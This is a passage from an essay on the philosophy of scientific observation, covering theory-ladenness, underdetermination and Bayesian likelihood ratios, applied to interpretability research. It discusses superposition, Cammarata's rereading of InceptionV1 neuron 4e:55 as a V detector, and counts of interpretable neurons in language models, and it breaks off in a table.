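Fodor replied in the same issue with *A Reply to Churchland's "Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality"* (1988), where he wrote that "nobody was offering innocence or a guaranty of truth". He argued that the assumptions built into vision concern matters such as how solid objects project onto the retina, and that very few scientific disputes depend on them. In his view, people can adapt to the lenses because growing bodies must keep readjusting hand-eye coordination. Consistent with this, animals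 adapt to such lenses much less if they are wheeled around passively than if they move themselves. He also argued that Churchland had not shown that the musicians and the caloric community had different experiences and not just different ways of describing them. Fodor conceded that attention is a "wild card" and that nobody yet knew how much long training could change perception.

In *Two Dimensions of Perceptual Theory Ladenness*, Ishida and Tsugita separate the question of whether theory shapes perceptual experience from whether it shapes perceptual judgment. Both sides of the debate then look partly right. Fodor has the better argument about experience, at least over short periods, but the caloric example shows that judgments can depend on theory even when experience doesn't.

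Psychologists still disagree about how experience affects vision. Hundreds of papers have reported that desires, emotions or beliefs change what people see. Chaz Firestone argues in *Précis of "Cognition does not affect perception"* (2019) that a few recurring mistakes account for all of this evidence, such as treating a change in what participants say or attend to as a change in what they see. Psychologists also disagree about the Müller-Lyer illusion. According to the "carpentered world" hypothesis, people who grow up among rectangular rooms learn to see the illusion more strongly, which would support Churchland's view that experience trains vision. Amir and Firestone (2025) reject this hypothesis in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, and Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* agrees with them. Other psychologists still report large differences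 between urban and rural groups on several illusions.

The outcome of this argument matters less for pictures of neural networks than one might expect. Everyone in the dispute over the Llama-2 map could see the same dots. Even if Fodor is entirely right that observers can agree on what they see, they can still disagree about what the dots reveal about the model.

### Data and phenomena

Philosophers also answered Hanson and Kuhn by giving human perception a smaller role in science. James Bogen and James Woodward argued in 1988 that scientists rarely test theories against individual observations. They distinguished data, the records an experiment produces, from phenomena, the stable facts scientists infer from them. For example, lead's melting point of about 327.5 degrees Celsius is a phenomenon. Individual thermometer readings scatter around this value because of impurities, drafts and the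 condition of the thermometer, and no theory of lead predicts each reading. Researchers infer the melting point by discarding faulty readings, averaging the rest and estimating the error.

When the physiologist Bernard Katz recorded electrical signals from nerves, his data reflected the placement of his electrodes, the slow decay of the nerve and even the footsteps of his teacher, A. V. Hill, on the stairs. Katz needed to know which bumps in the record came from the nerve and which came from Hill's footsteps. He could investigate this causal question whatever he believed about nerves, for example by checking whether a bump appeared when someone walked past.

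A single feature visualization is a datum in this sense. The claim that a neuron responds to fur is about a phenomenon, so it should still hold when the starting noise, constraints and method change. Two researchers who interpret one image differently can therefore produce 50 more under varied conditions and see which patterns persist. This removes disagreements that come from the quirks of one image, though the researchers may still interpret the stable patterns differently.

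### Why people trust microscopes

The philosopher Ian Hacking asked why biologists believe what they see under a microscope, given that the image depends on so much optical theory. In a 1981 essay and the book *Representing and Intervening* (1983), he argued that their confidence doesn't rest mainly on the theory. Many biologists know little optics, and they learn to use a microscope by doing things with it. For example, they inject fluid into a cell and watch the needle enter and the cell change shape. It would be strange for an artifact of the lenses to respond so reliably to what they do.

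Hacking also appealed to agreement between instruments. Small dense bodies in blood platelets appear in the same arrangement under an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope, which work on different physical principles. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if two unrelated processes repeatedly produced the same false pattern. Cajal had reasoned similarly when he checked his silver stain with methylene blue.

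Another example was the fine metal grids that biologists use to locate parts of a specimen. The manufacturer draws a grid with a letter in each square, shrinks it photographically until the letters are invisible to the naked eye, and deposits metal on the result. Under the microscope, the letters reappear in the right squares. Because people made the grid, they know what the microscope should show and can check whether it does.

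All three arguments apply to neural networks, but not equally well. Intervention is easier than in biology, because a researcher can set any activation to any value and repeat the experiment exactly. Manufactured grids also have a counterpart, since a researcher can build or train a small network whose workings she knows and test the tool on it. Hacking's argument from agreement is harder to apply, because it requires instruments that are unlikely to share the same error. A list of top examples for a neuron and an automated description written from that list will agree, but both come from the same few inputs, so if the dataset is misleading, both will be misleading in the same way.

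### Underdetermination is a different problem

Evidence underdetermines a choice between theories when it fits more than one of them. This can happen even when everyone observes perfectly. Suppose a sealed machine takes in a number and returns a number. Someone enters 0 and gets 0, then enters 1 and gets 1. One person thinks the machine copies its input, and another thinks it squares its input. They agree about what they saw, but 0 and 1 are their own squares, so the results fit both theories. Entering 2 would distinguish between the theories, since copying gives 2 and squaring gives 4.

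The chemists Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier were in a similar position. Priestley taught Lavoisier to test a gas by mixing it with what we now call nitric oxide, in a tube standing in water, and reading the change in the water level. Priestley believed that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston, and he took the change to show how much of it the gas contained. Lavoisier came to think the change showed the amount of oxygen. He still reported the same water levels as Priestley after he had abandoned phlogiston, and those readings could not show which theory was right.

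In the 1920s, Hans Pettersson's laboratory in Vienna and Ernest Rutherford's in Cambridge disagreed about whether certain elements, including silicon, give off particles when exposed to radiation. Observers sat in the dark and counted faint flashes on a screen. Pettersson's assistants saw flashes from silicon, but Rutherford's did not. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick went to Vienna and, without telling the assistants, alternated normal runs with runs in which no particle could reach the screen. The assistants reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both. Their expectations had probably affected what they reported, so the observations were theory-laden. But the choice between the theories was not underdetermined, because real flashes should have stopped when Chadwick blocked the particles. Both laboratories accepted that the Vienna data were unreliable.

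Some underdetermination is unavoidable. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary philosophy of science* notes that nobody can deduce a theory from observations, since theories make claims about all cases and observations are always finite. Duhem pointed out that a theory also usually yields a prediction only in combination with other assumptions, so when the prediction fails, the theory's defenders can blame one of those instead. Suppose a researcher removes a direction from a language model's activations, expecting the model to lose track of geography, and nothing happens. She might conclude that the model doesn't use that information, that she removed the wrong direction, or that another part of the network compensated. She would need separate experiments to check each possibility.

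It also matters whether a further test could decide between the theories. The copying and squaring machines give different outputs for the input 2, but some pairs of theories might agree on every possible measurement. Researchers can measure far more in a neural network than Golgi and Cajal could in a brain, which lets them decide between many rival theories, though mathematicians have shown that some cases can't be settled even with complete data.

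### A worked example with probabilities

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating beliefs given evidence, can separate these problems numerically. Suppose either theory A or theory B is true of some network. Ana gives A a probability of 0.8, and Ben gives it 0.2. The arithmetic is easiest with odds, the probability of A divided by the probability of B. Ana's odds are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and Ben's are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25.

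The strength of a piece of evidence for theory A over theory B is its likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if A is true divided by its probability if B is true. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back into a probability.

Suppose a picture shows a pattern that would appear 60 percent of the time under either theory. The ratio is 0.6 / 0.6 = 1, so neither Ana nor Ben should change their view, however striking the picture is. Then suppose they run a test whose result has a probability of 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B. The ratio is 9. Ana's odds rise to 36, a probability of 36 / 37, or about 0.97. Ben's rise to 2.25, a probability of 2.25 / 3.25, or about 0.69. Ben started out fairly confident that A was false and now thinks it is probably true. A second, independent test of the same strength would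 bring him to about 0.95.

These calculations assume that Ana and Ben agree about the ratio. Suppose instead that they look at a picture made with a tool that Ana trusts. She thinks the pattern has a probability of 0.6 under A and 0.2 under B, a ratio of 3. Ben suspects that the tool produces its neatest patterns when there is nothing to find, so he reverses the two probabilities and gets a ratio of 1/3. Ana's odds rise to 12 and Ben's fall to about 0.08, so after seeing the same picture, both are more confident and they disagree more than before.

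| Evidence | Ana's probability for A | Ben's probability for A |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Picture, both take the ratio to be 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Test, both take the ratio to be 9 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Picture, Ana takes the ratio to be 3 and Ben 1/3 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

A likelihood ratio of 1 means the picture supports both theories equally, which is a case of underdetermination. Theory-ladenness can appear as a disagreement about the ratio. Ana and Ben disagree even though both reason correctly, because they start from different beliefs about the tool. More pictures from the same tool would only widen their disagreement.

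They could, however, measure the ratio. Suppose they build 50 networks in which A is true and 50 in which B is true, and run the tool on all of them. If the pattern appears in 30 of each, the ratio is 1, and both should return to the confidence they had before seeing the pattern. If it appears in 45 of the first group and 5 of the second, the ratio is 9, and Ben should move toward Ana's view. This works only if the networks they build resemble the one they care about. Ben may dispute that, but it is a narrower question than the one they began with.

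The calculation also shows why Hacking wanted independent instruments. Suppose Ana makes a second picture from the same activations. If she counts it as new evidence with a ratio of 3, her odds rise from 12 to 36. But if the second picture was bound to look like the first, its ratio is 1, and her odds should stay at 12.

### Applying the argument to neural networks

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply these ideas to research on neural networks. They reject what the philosopher Mel Andrews calls the theory-free ideal, the hope that enough data would make theory unnecessary. They consider explanations of a network theory-laden because the best one depends partly on the concepts and expectations of the person who needs it. They note that researchers can agree on the data and the statistics but interpret them differently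 because they hold different theories.

Their main example is the sparse autoencoder. Anyone who uses one to find a network's features has already assumed that features are directions and that only a few are active at a time, though the method may seem to need no human guidance. Some versions keep only the largest activations, so their users also assume that a feature is rarely both weakly active and important.

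Millikan's experiment suggests how to tell when such assumptions do harm. Training pushes a sparse autoencoder to use only a few entries at a time, so its sparsity is no evidence that the network's own features are sparse. But training cannot guarantee that those few entries will preserve what the network needs. GPT-4 performed worse with rewritten activations, which shows that the method can produce unfavorable results.

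Ayonrinde and Jaburi also call explanations value-laden, because whether one is good depends on what people want to do with it. They quote a maxim from the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". Suppose an explanation correctly predicts a model's behavior on 95 percent of inputs. This may satisfy someone who wants to steer the model roughly, but not someone who must guarantee that it never gives a dangerous answer. These two people might argue about whether the explanation is right when they actually disagree about how much error to accept, so it would help them to state their standards but not to get a better picture of the network.

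Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not conclude from this that any interpretation is as good as another. They require an explanation in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that looks for causal mechanisms, to concern the network itself, refer to things that really exist in it, trace causes step by step, and be falsifiable. They explain the first three requirements at some length but say little about falsifiability. In practice, falsifiability should at least mean that the researcher can name a result that would count against the explanation.

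Ayonrinde and Jaburi do provide a standard that could produce such results. They ask that the intermediate steps of an explanation match the network's activations at each layer, because an explanation may predict a network's outputs but be wrong about how it reaches them. For example, a program could find 3 × 4 by adding 4 three times or by looking up the answer in a table. Both methods output 12, but only the addition produces the intermediate values 4 and 8.

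Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that an explanation that passes this test and also predicts the effects of interventions is probably close to the truth, since its success would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence. This is a version of the "no miracles" argument, which philosophers use to defend the reality of things like electrons. It is persuasive against explanations made up after the fact, but less so against a rival that makes the same predictions, because success then favors both equally. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that each network has a single ideal explanation, but that claim needs its own support. They also admit that the statistical tests researchers run may be much too weak to justify the conclusion.

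They are more specific about what it takes for a network to represent a property, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information in its task, and altering the activations must be able to make the network misrepresent the property. The Llama-2 map met the first condition. To test the second, a researcher could erase the location information and see whether the model gets worse at geography questions. To test the third, she could replace the activations for Paris with values that the probe reads as Tokyo and see whether the model starts to answer as if Paris were in Japan.

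## One image-model neuron, read in 2020 and again in 2026

The modern dispute most like Golgi and Cajal's is about a single neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1, but here one man has defended both sides. In 2020, Nick Cammarata co-wrote the essay *Zoom In*, which presented the neuron as a mixture of unrelated things. In October 2026, by then at the AI company Goodfire, he published an essay arguing that he and his colleagues had misread the neuron.

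### The neuron and the circuit

The neuron is number 55 in layer 4e, one of the last layers of the network, so researchers call it 4e:55. Olah and colleagues reported that it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and wrote that it "isn't responding to some commonality of cars and cat faces". Their evidence was feature visualization, which produced optimized images showing the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

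The researchers had set a much higher standard for the curve detectors, a family of neurons in the early layer 3b, giving seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. They optimized images, checked which photographs activated the neurons strongly or moderately, and tested the neurons on artificial curves. They rotated photographs and found that as one neuron stopped responding, the neuron for the next angle started. They read a curve-detecting procedure from the incoming weights and checked that later neurons used the output to detect shapes such as circles and spirals. Finally, they set weights by hand to build curve detectors that behaved much like the originals. A follow-up article, *Curve Detectors*, also examined weak activations and concluded that any second function would have to be rare. The researchers cited only the optimized images as evidence against a shared theme in what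 activates 4e:55.

Mixed neurons were a serious obstacle to the plan to explain a network one connection at a time. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, a single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

Olah and colleagues suggested an explanation for such neurons based on a circuit, which is a small group of neurons and the weights that connect them. Layer 4c contains a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The researchers expected to find another car detector in the next layer, but the car neuron's strongest connections seemed to lead to several neurons that mainly detected dogs.

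Their interpretation depended on layer 4c having a clean car detector before the network mixed cars with dogs. If the network had never separated the two, the mixing might just have been a failure to tell them apart. They concluded that it was useful, because it stored the car without devoting a neuron to it. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same photograph, so later layers could still determine which was present. They called this superposition.

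Suppose the next layer has four dog neurons, each of which responds to a different kind of dog, and a car adds 0.5 to all four. A later neuron could detect the car by giving each of them a weight of 0.5 and subtracting 0.5 from the total. For a car, the total is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, so the neuron outputs 0.5. For a dog that activates one of the four at a strength of 1, the total is only 0.5, so the output is 0. A researcher would then miss the car only by looking at the four neurons one at a time. This version of the theory predicts that some later neuron combines the dog neurons in roughly this way, which researchers can check.

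### What the small networks added

One circuit could not show that networks generally store features this way, or even that training can produce the arrangement. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues tested whether training can produce it, using networks small enough to understand completely. Each input was a list of random numbers, each representing the strength of one feature. A feature was zero with some fixed probability and otherwise was a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to compress the list into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it.

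The network turns the input x into a shorter list h = Wx, where W is a table of weights. It then reconstructs the input as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped and b is a list of constants. Training reduces the squared error for each feature, weighted by that feature's importance.

The smallest case has two features and one neuron. The first feature has a weight of 1, the second has a weight of −1, and b is zero. Suppose each feature has strength 1 when present. If only the first is present, the neuron's value is 1. Multiplying by the two weights gives (1, −1), and the ReLU turns this into (1, 0), which is correct. If only the second is present, the neuron's value is −1 and the reconstruction is (0, 1), also correct. If both are present, they cancel, and the network reconstructs neither.

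Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1 and is present 1 percent of the time, independently of the other. Both are present in 1 case in 10,000, with a squared error of 2, so the average error is 0.0002. A network that stored only the first feature and always output 0 for the second would have an average error of 0.01, which is 50 times as large. If each feature were present 90 percent of the time, sharing would give an average error of 1.62, compared with 0.9 for storing only the first feature.

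The trained networks behaved much as this arithmetic suggests. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues used 20 features and five neurons, and made each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. The network without the ReLU always kept the five most important features. The network with the ReLU stored more as the features became rarer, as the smaller five-feature network had. At first it did this by placing pairs of less important features in opposite directions, as in the example above. The pattern was similar with 80 features and 20 neurons.

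This showed that superposition can happen, and the result was strong because the researchers had created the features and so knew the right answer. It was weaker support for the interpretation of InceptionV1. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear" what to generalize to real networks. Their features were entries in a list, with no shape or color that two might share, so the experiment could not have produced a neuron that combined two things because they look alike. They also trained the network to reconstruct every feature, so some part of it had to read the hidden ones. In InceptionV1, it was an open question whether the neuron combined things because they look alike, and whether any part of the network read hidden features.

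### The rereading

Cammarata calls his essay an informal working hypothesis. He rejects superposition for both 4e:55 and the car circuit, which he says was the only one of its kind he ever saw.

The journalist 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes a new interpretation in which 4e:55 detects a V shape. The neuron responds to the pointed face of a fox, jets of flame, the fronts of cars and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat. Round faces, balls and wheels make its sum negative, which the ReLU then turns into zero.

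The dog neurons in the car circuit detect pose. They respond to an object that faces the camera and looks the same on both sides, whether it is a dog or a car. A car seen from the front activates them because it has this pose, and they pass the information that something is facing forward to later neurons, some of which classify cars and others dogs. Cammarata says he and Olah had thought the car was hidden in the dog neurons and that later neurons could recover it, but that "nothing reads that combination".

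Pose detectors would fit in with other neurons in this network. Olah and colleagues had already found separate neurons for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, which inhibit each other before later neurons respond to both. They had also found neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and a blur on the other, which puzzled them at first but turned out to help find the edges of objects. Similarly, someone who knew no thermodynamics might conclude that a neuron detected two unrelated things if it responded both when a gas got hotter and when two gases mixed, although both events increase entropy.

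### How the optimized images could mislead

Olah and colleagues had argued that feature visualization establishes a causal link, because it adds to the image only what makes the neuron more active. This is roughly true, but it leaves out how much each addition increases the activation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 times the strength of a V shape plus 1 times the amount of fur. The best possible image has a perfect V and a great deal of fur, and scores 11, while the same image without fur would score 10. The optimizer adds the fur anyway, and a person looking at the finished image sees a furry animal, even though fur contributes only one-eleventh of the activation.

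高 reports that Cammarata attributes the whiskers and fur in the images for 4e:55 to a shortcut of this kind. InceptionV1's training photographs include many cats and dogs, so the network has many neurons that respond to them, and the optimizer can use those neurons to raise 4e:55's activation.

In the car circuit, the problem was that the optimizer kept arriving at dogs, which were far more common than cars in the training photographs. The optimizer improves an image in small steps, so it can stop at a picture that no small change would improve, even though a very different picture would also activate the neuron strongly. If it stopped at a dog, a pose detector would look like a dog detector, and its connection to cars would look out of place.

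Cammarata's team adjusted the constraints so that the optimized image would activate the network along routes that real photographs also use. They also generated images that pushed each neuron's sum as low as possible. These changes are sensible, but the new constraints are assumptions too. They favor images that resemble photographs, and people see themes more easily in those. A clearer picture could mean either that the old tool obscured a simple neuron or that the new tool makes every neuron look simpler than it is.

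### Recursive generalization

Cammarata replaces superposition with what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron begins by detecting one thing and, as training continues, extends to something similar, then to something similar to that. His example from a language model is a neuron that detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". 高 gives a visual example, in which a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers extends to other yellow things, to round things and to dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli.

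Under superposition, even unrelated things can share a neuron because they rarely interfere with each other. In recursive generalization, each new thing the neuron comes to detect resembles something it already detects, though the first and last may have nothing obvious in common. Cammarata finds recursive generalization much less worrying, because a researcher can understand the neuron by following the chain of resemblances, without first disentangling the network.

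But people can connect almost any two concepts through a chain of plausible links. If every concept has 20 plausible neighbors, three steps can reach up to 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 concepts. A story that connects cats to cars after the fact is therefore weak evidence that a neuron developed that way.

The theory makes a firmer prediction about training. If a neuron grows by small extensions, the intermediate links should appear before the distant ones. Researchers can check this by saving copies of a network as it learns. "Diy" should activate the neuron in an earlier copy than "do it yourself". If the distant item appeared first, or without any intermediate link, that would count against the theory. Cammarata says he has watched neurons grow this way and that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. This is better evidence than a chain reconstructed from a finished network, although he still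 has to judge what counts as a small step.

### Is it really a V?

The V interpretation came mainly from re-examining the neuron with better images and a new idea of what to look for. A person looking for V shapes will find many of them. A cat has pointed ears and a narrow muzzle, and the lines of a car's hood often converge toward the grille. Cat legs, which were on the original list, can form an upside-down V, depending on how the cat stands.

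Photographs of cats and cars therefore do little to help us choose between the theories, since both predict that these will activate the neuron and that most of them will contain a V. The flames and water jets are more informative because a V detector should respond to them. A neuron that happened to store several unrelated features might respond to them too, but there would be no particular reason for the extra items to be V-shaped.

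How much they tell us depends on how easily the observer sees a V. Suppose a strict observer finds one in 20 percent of randomly chosen kinds of object. The chance of finding one in both of two unrelated extras is then 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If a V detector would almost certainly produce this result, the likelihood ratio favors the V detector by about 25 to 1. For a generous observer who finds a V in 70 percent of objects, the chance is 0.49 and the ratio is only about 2 to 1. Someone could measure this rate by mixing the neuron's top examples with random photographs and asking people who don't know which are which to mark the V's.

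The 2020 interpretation gave no reason to expect round shapes to lower the neuron's sum, so the negative responses to them are new evidence about what the neuron computes. But because of the ReLU, later neurons receive the same signal from a ball as from anything else that fails to activate 4e:55. The negative responses therefore can't show that the rest of the network uses the contrast between pointed and round shapes.

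Artificial images would provide a more direct test, as they did for the curve detectors. A researcher could use them to separate the V from everything that usually comes with it, and the two theories would predict different results.

| Test image | If the neuron detects a V | If it stores separate cat and car features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat face or car front | Strong response | Strong response |
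| Plain V with no fur or metal | Strong response | Weak response |
| Cat face redrawn with rounded outlines | Weak response | Fairly strong response |
| Eyes and whiskers with no V | Weak response | Fairly strong response |

The answer could also fall in between. A neuron might respond a little to a plain V and much more to a furry one. "V detector" would then describe it better than "cat and car neuron", but still incompletely.

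### Does anything read the hidden car?

The evidence about the car circuit is different because Cammarata's team tested the network as well as looking at pictures of it. According to 高, they traced how changes in one neuron affected later ones and removed connections to see what happened. If the network stored the car in the dog neurons through superposition, some later part of the network has to retrieve it. Cammarata reports that nothing does, which is the strongest part of his case against the original interpretation of this circuit.

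This is still a claim that something is absent, so its reliability depends on how the team searched. Suppose the network represents a car evenly across 100 neurons, each with an activation of 0.1, and a later neuron connects to each of them with a weight of 0.1. The later neuron's total input from them is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Removing any one connection lowers that total by only 1 percent, which a researcher could easily dismiss as noise. To rule out this arrangement, she would have to remove all 100 connections at once.

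She could then measure which of the network's abilities suffered. If the combination stores the car, removing it should make the network worse at recognizing cars from any angle. If the neurons carry pose, the damage should mostly affect cars and dogs that face the camera. The network does recognize cars, so if the information doesn't travel through this combination, she should also be able to find the route it does take, perhaps through neurons for wheels and windows.

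Even a complete success here would settle the question for only one circuit, and would not show that other neurons in InceptionV1 are free of superposition. But that circuit was the original example of superposition in an image model, and Cammarata says he knows of no other published example with the right structure. This considerably weakens the original argument.

### Retraining the network

Cammarata also trained new versions of InceptionV1, keeping the size and training data the same but adding later architectural improvements meant to help deep layers learn. When he and his colleagues first studied the original, they could interpret almost none of its last-layer neurons. In the new version, he finds 99 to 100 percent of last-layer neurons easily interpretable.

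The experiment is useful because it kept the number of neurons fixed. If neurons were mixed because the network had too many features to fit, the new version should have had much the same problem. Cammarata concludes that the late layers of the original were messy because of flaws in its design, and that weak tools made them look worse.

However, a retrained network has new weights, and no neuron in its last layer is 4e:55, so a clean layer there doesn't tell us what 4e:55 detects. The new design may also have reduced the need for superposition. Many modern image networks have residual connections, which carry information past a layer without changing it, so each layer may need to hold fewer features. Superposition could then be the right explanation for the old network even if it is absent from the new one.

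It is also unclear what "easily interpretable" means. A person may quickly form a clear idea of what a neuron detects from a set of images, but that idea still needs testing. The seven arguments for curve detectors show how much work this takes for one family of neurons.

Cammarata then varied the size of the network over a 300-fold range. He reports that neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories but did not combine unrelated things. One neuron detected many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds. In a harsher test, layer 3b was reportedly reduced from 480 neurons to 10 and the network was retrained from the start. All 10 neurons remained interpretable. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing about 10 neurons that each detected a curve at a particular angle.

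These results fit poorly with the view that networks start mixing unrelated things whenever they run out of room. But Elhage and colleagues found that superposition also requires features to be rare. Most photographs contain curves and circles somewhere, so an early layer may be a poor place to look for superposition, although a curve at one exact angle and position is less common.

Broad neurons could also coexist with superposition. If one neuron detects all cars, the network might still store particular kinds of car in combinations of neurons. Researchers could test this by measuring how well the smaller network tells these kinds apart. If it no longer can, it has probably dropped the finer features, as Cammarata's account suggests. If it still can, it must store the information somewhere, and a list of clearly labeled neurons would not show where.

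Cammarata also retrained the original architecture, which is a closer comparison. Its deep layers were still messy, but when he followed the least legible neurons he could find, they had expanded to respond to features he considered reasonably related. This evidence again depends on his judgment of which features are related.

The same retraining would allow a test that relies less on judgment. Cammarata points out that if a network put unrelated things in one neuron, it could have combined them in many almost equally good ways. A researcher could therefore train the original architecture 20 times from different random starting weights. If cats and cars share a neuron only because they don't interfere, the neurons that detect cats should often respond to something other than cars as well, such as boats or mushrooms. If they share it because both contain a V shape, pointed things should keep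 sharing neurons.

### What splitting the neuron can show

Researchers have also trained sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1, and these split some polysemantic neurons into parts that each look more like a single thing. Others took the photographs that most activate a mixed neuron and found combinations of neurons in the same layer that separate those photographs into groups. The results may seem to favor superposition, because both methods recover separate features from a mixed neuron.

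But a neuron that detects V shapes could also be split into separate cat and car directions. Suppose a layer has one neuron for V shapes, one for fur and one for metal. A cat sets the V and fur neurons to 1, and a car sets the V and metal neurons to 1. Adding the V and fur activations gives 2 for the cat and 1 for the car, so subtracting 1 leaves a signal only for the cat. This gives a direction for "V-shaped and furry", and the same method with the metal neuron gives one for "V-shaped and metallic". Finding these directions doesn't show that the V neuron was storing two unrelated things.

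Cammarata makes a stronger claim against the autoencoders, suggesting that the supposed hidden features may be products of the tool. Cammarata reports that the autoencoders' directions responded several times more broadly than the original neurons. This result counts against the assumption that autoencoder directions are always cleaner than neurons. It is weaker evidence that the directions are artificial, because their breadth may depend on the autoencoder's size and training.

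Superposition and the V are not the only two possibilities, because a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. A network could multiply two numbers x and y by computing (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, which equals xy. A neuron that helped compute the first term would respond when either number was large, so it might seem to have two jobs. But the network would not need superposition, since two neurons could hold the two numbers. So if the artificial images showed that 4e:55 ignores plain V's, Cammarata would be wrong about what it detects, but he could still be right that superposition is not the reason it looks polysemantic.

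Most of the reported objections to his essay concern its much wider claim that neural networks in general are easier to understand than researchers thought. Chris Potts of Stanford University, for example, called this claim little more than a hunch, according to a 2026 news report from newsroomamerica.com. The claim depends far more on language models, which Tigges and colleagues examined in a companion paper in November 2026.

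## Measurements on language-model neurons

Cammarata's wider claim is that researchers can understand a language model by studying its neurons directly, without a sparse autoencoder. The evidence is mostly counts and experiments, which can answer questions that a list of top examples leaves open, such as how much a neuron's weak activations matter and whether a description of the neuron still holds on new text. But we would also expect several of the results if the theory of superposition were correct.

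### Gates and poles

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to.

A neuron in most recent models computes two weighted sums. It passes one of them, the gate, through a function close to the ReLU, then multiplies the result by the other sum to get its activation. If the gate is 2, the function gives about 1.76. If the other sum is 3, the activation is about 5.3, and if it is −3, the activation is about −5.3. The neuron then multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers, its output vector, and adds the product to the residual stream. A negative activation therefore changes the residual stream in the opposite direction from a positive one.

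A neuron's positive and negative activations are its two poles, and they can respond to different things. Cammarata counts them separately. This is reasonable, since the poles have opposite effects, but it makes neurons look more monosemantic. If a neuron activates positively on French and negatively on dates, both poles are monosemantic, but someone counting whole neurons would call it polysemantic.

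### From 2 percent to 90 percent

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic researchers had a rater score the neurons of a small one-layer language model on a rubric that went up to 14. As Cammarata recalls, the median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The median feature from a sparse autoencoder scored 12.

In the same year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe each neuron in a version of GPT-2, then to predict the neuron's activations from the description alone. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the descriptions captured more than half of the variance in activations for 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7 percent.

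Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, roughly 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. He calls these audits preliminary.

The 1.7 and 90 percent figures are not directly comparable because the models, tools and pass marks all differ. If a description correctly predicted a neuron's strongest activations but missed many weak ones that account for 60 percent of the variance, the neuron would fail OpenAI's test, but an auditor could still say that it has one main job. Finding out how much of the difference comes from the models would require running the same test on all of them.

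Cammarata acknowledges how much his own number depends on such choices. One neuron in his essay responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technologies of the era. If the activations were 10 for the Titanic, 4 for other voyages and 2 for steam engines, an auditor who ignored everything below 5 would find one job, and one who ignored everything below 1 would find three. A third might label all of it "the age of steam" and count one job. When Cammarata counts only strong activations, about 97 percent of the neurons in the sets he has examined more closely are not arbitrary mixtures, though he notes that these samples are small.

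The auditing tool can also make a neuron seem to have more functions than it does. Some of the Titanic neuron's activations looked unrelated to ships because the tool examined only the preceding text, while the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". This is a good reason to distrust a quick verdict of polysemanticity. But if auditors recheck only the neurons that seem polysemantic, they will miss those wrongly judged to have a single function.

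A high share of clean neurons doesn't by itself refute superposition, because even in the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, the most important features could each have their own dimension. The 90 percent figure does count against the stronger view, which the 2023 results encouraged, that nearly every neuron in a language model responds to a mix of unrelated things. Cammarata thinks the exact percentage matters less than why things share a neuron, which superposition and recursive generalization explain differently.

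### How many activations a model needs

Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, tried to rely less on such judgments. They listed in advance the ways neurons could prove to be poor units: few might have identifiable roles, they might respond strongly to things that no short description covers, or their descriptions might be too vague to predict anything.

The researchers tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer divides most of its neurons into groups called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token. The chosen experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons in total. For each token, the researchers kept the 320 strongest activations among these neurons and set the other 92.2 percent to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9 percent. If the loss had started at 2.0, for example, the typical probability the model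 gave to the correct token would have fallen from about 13.5 percent to 12.8 percent.

This is useful evidence that a neuron's strong activations produce most of its effect, which supports concentrating on them when studying the neuron. It doesn't distinguish clean neurons from superposition in general, because superposition also predicts many weak activations, caused by interference, whose removal should do little harm. The experiment does count against a version of superposition in which the network spreads each feature thinly over a great many neurons, because deleting the weak activations would then have erased the features.

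All of these numbers came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models. It allowed the same 2.9 percent rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. In all four families of dense models, which use every neuron on every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many for each token.

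| Dense family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
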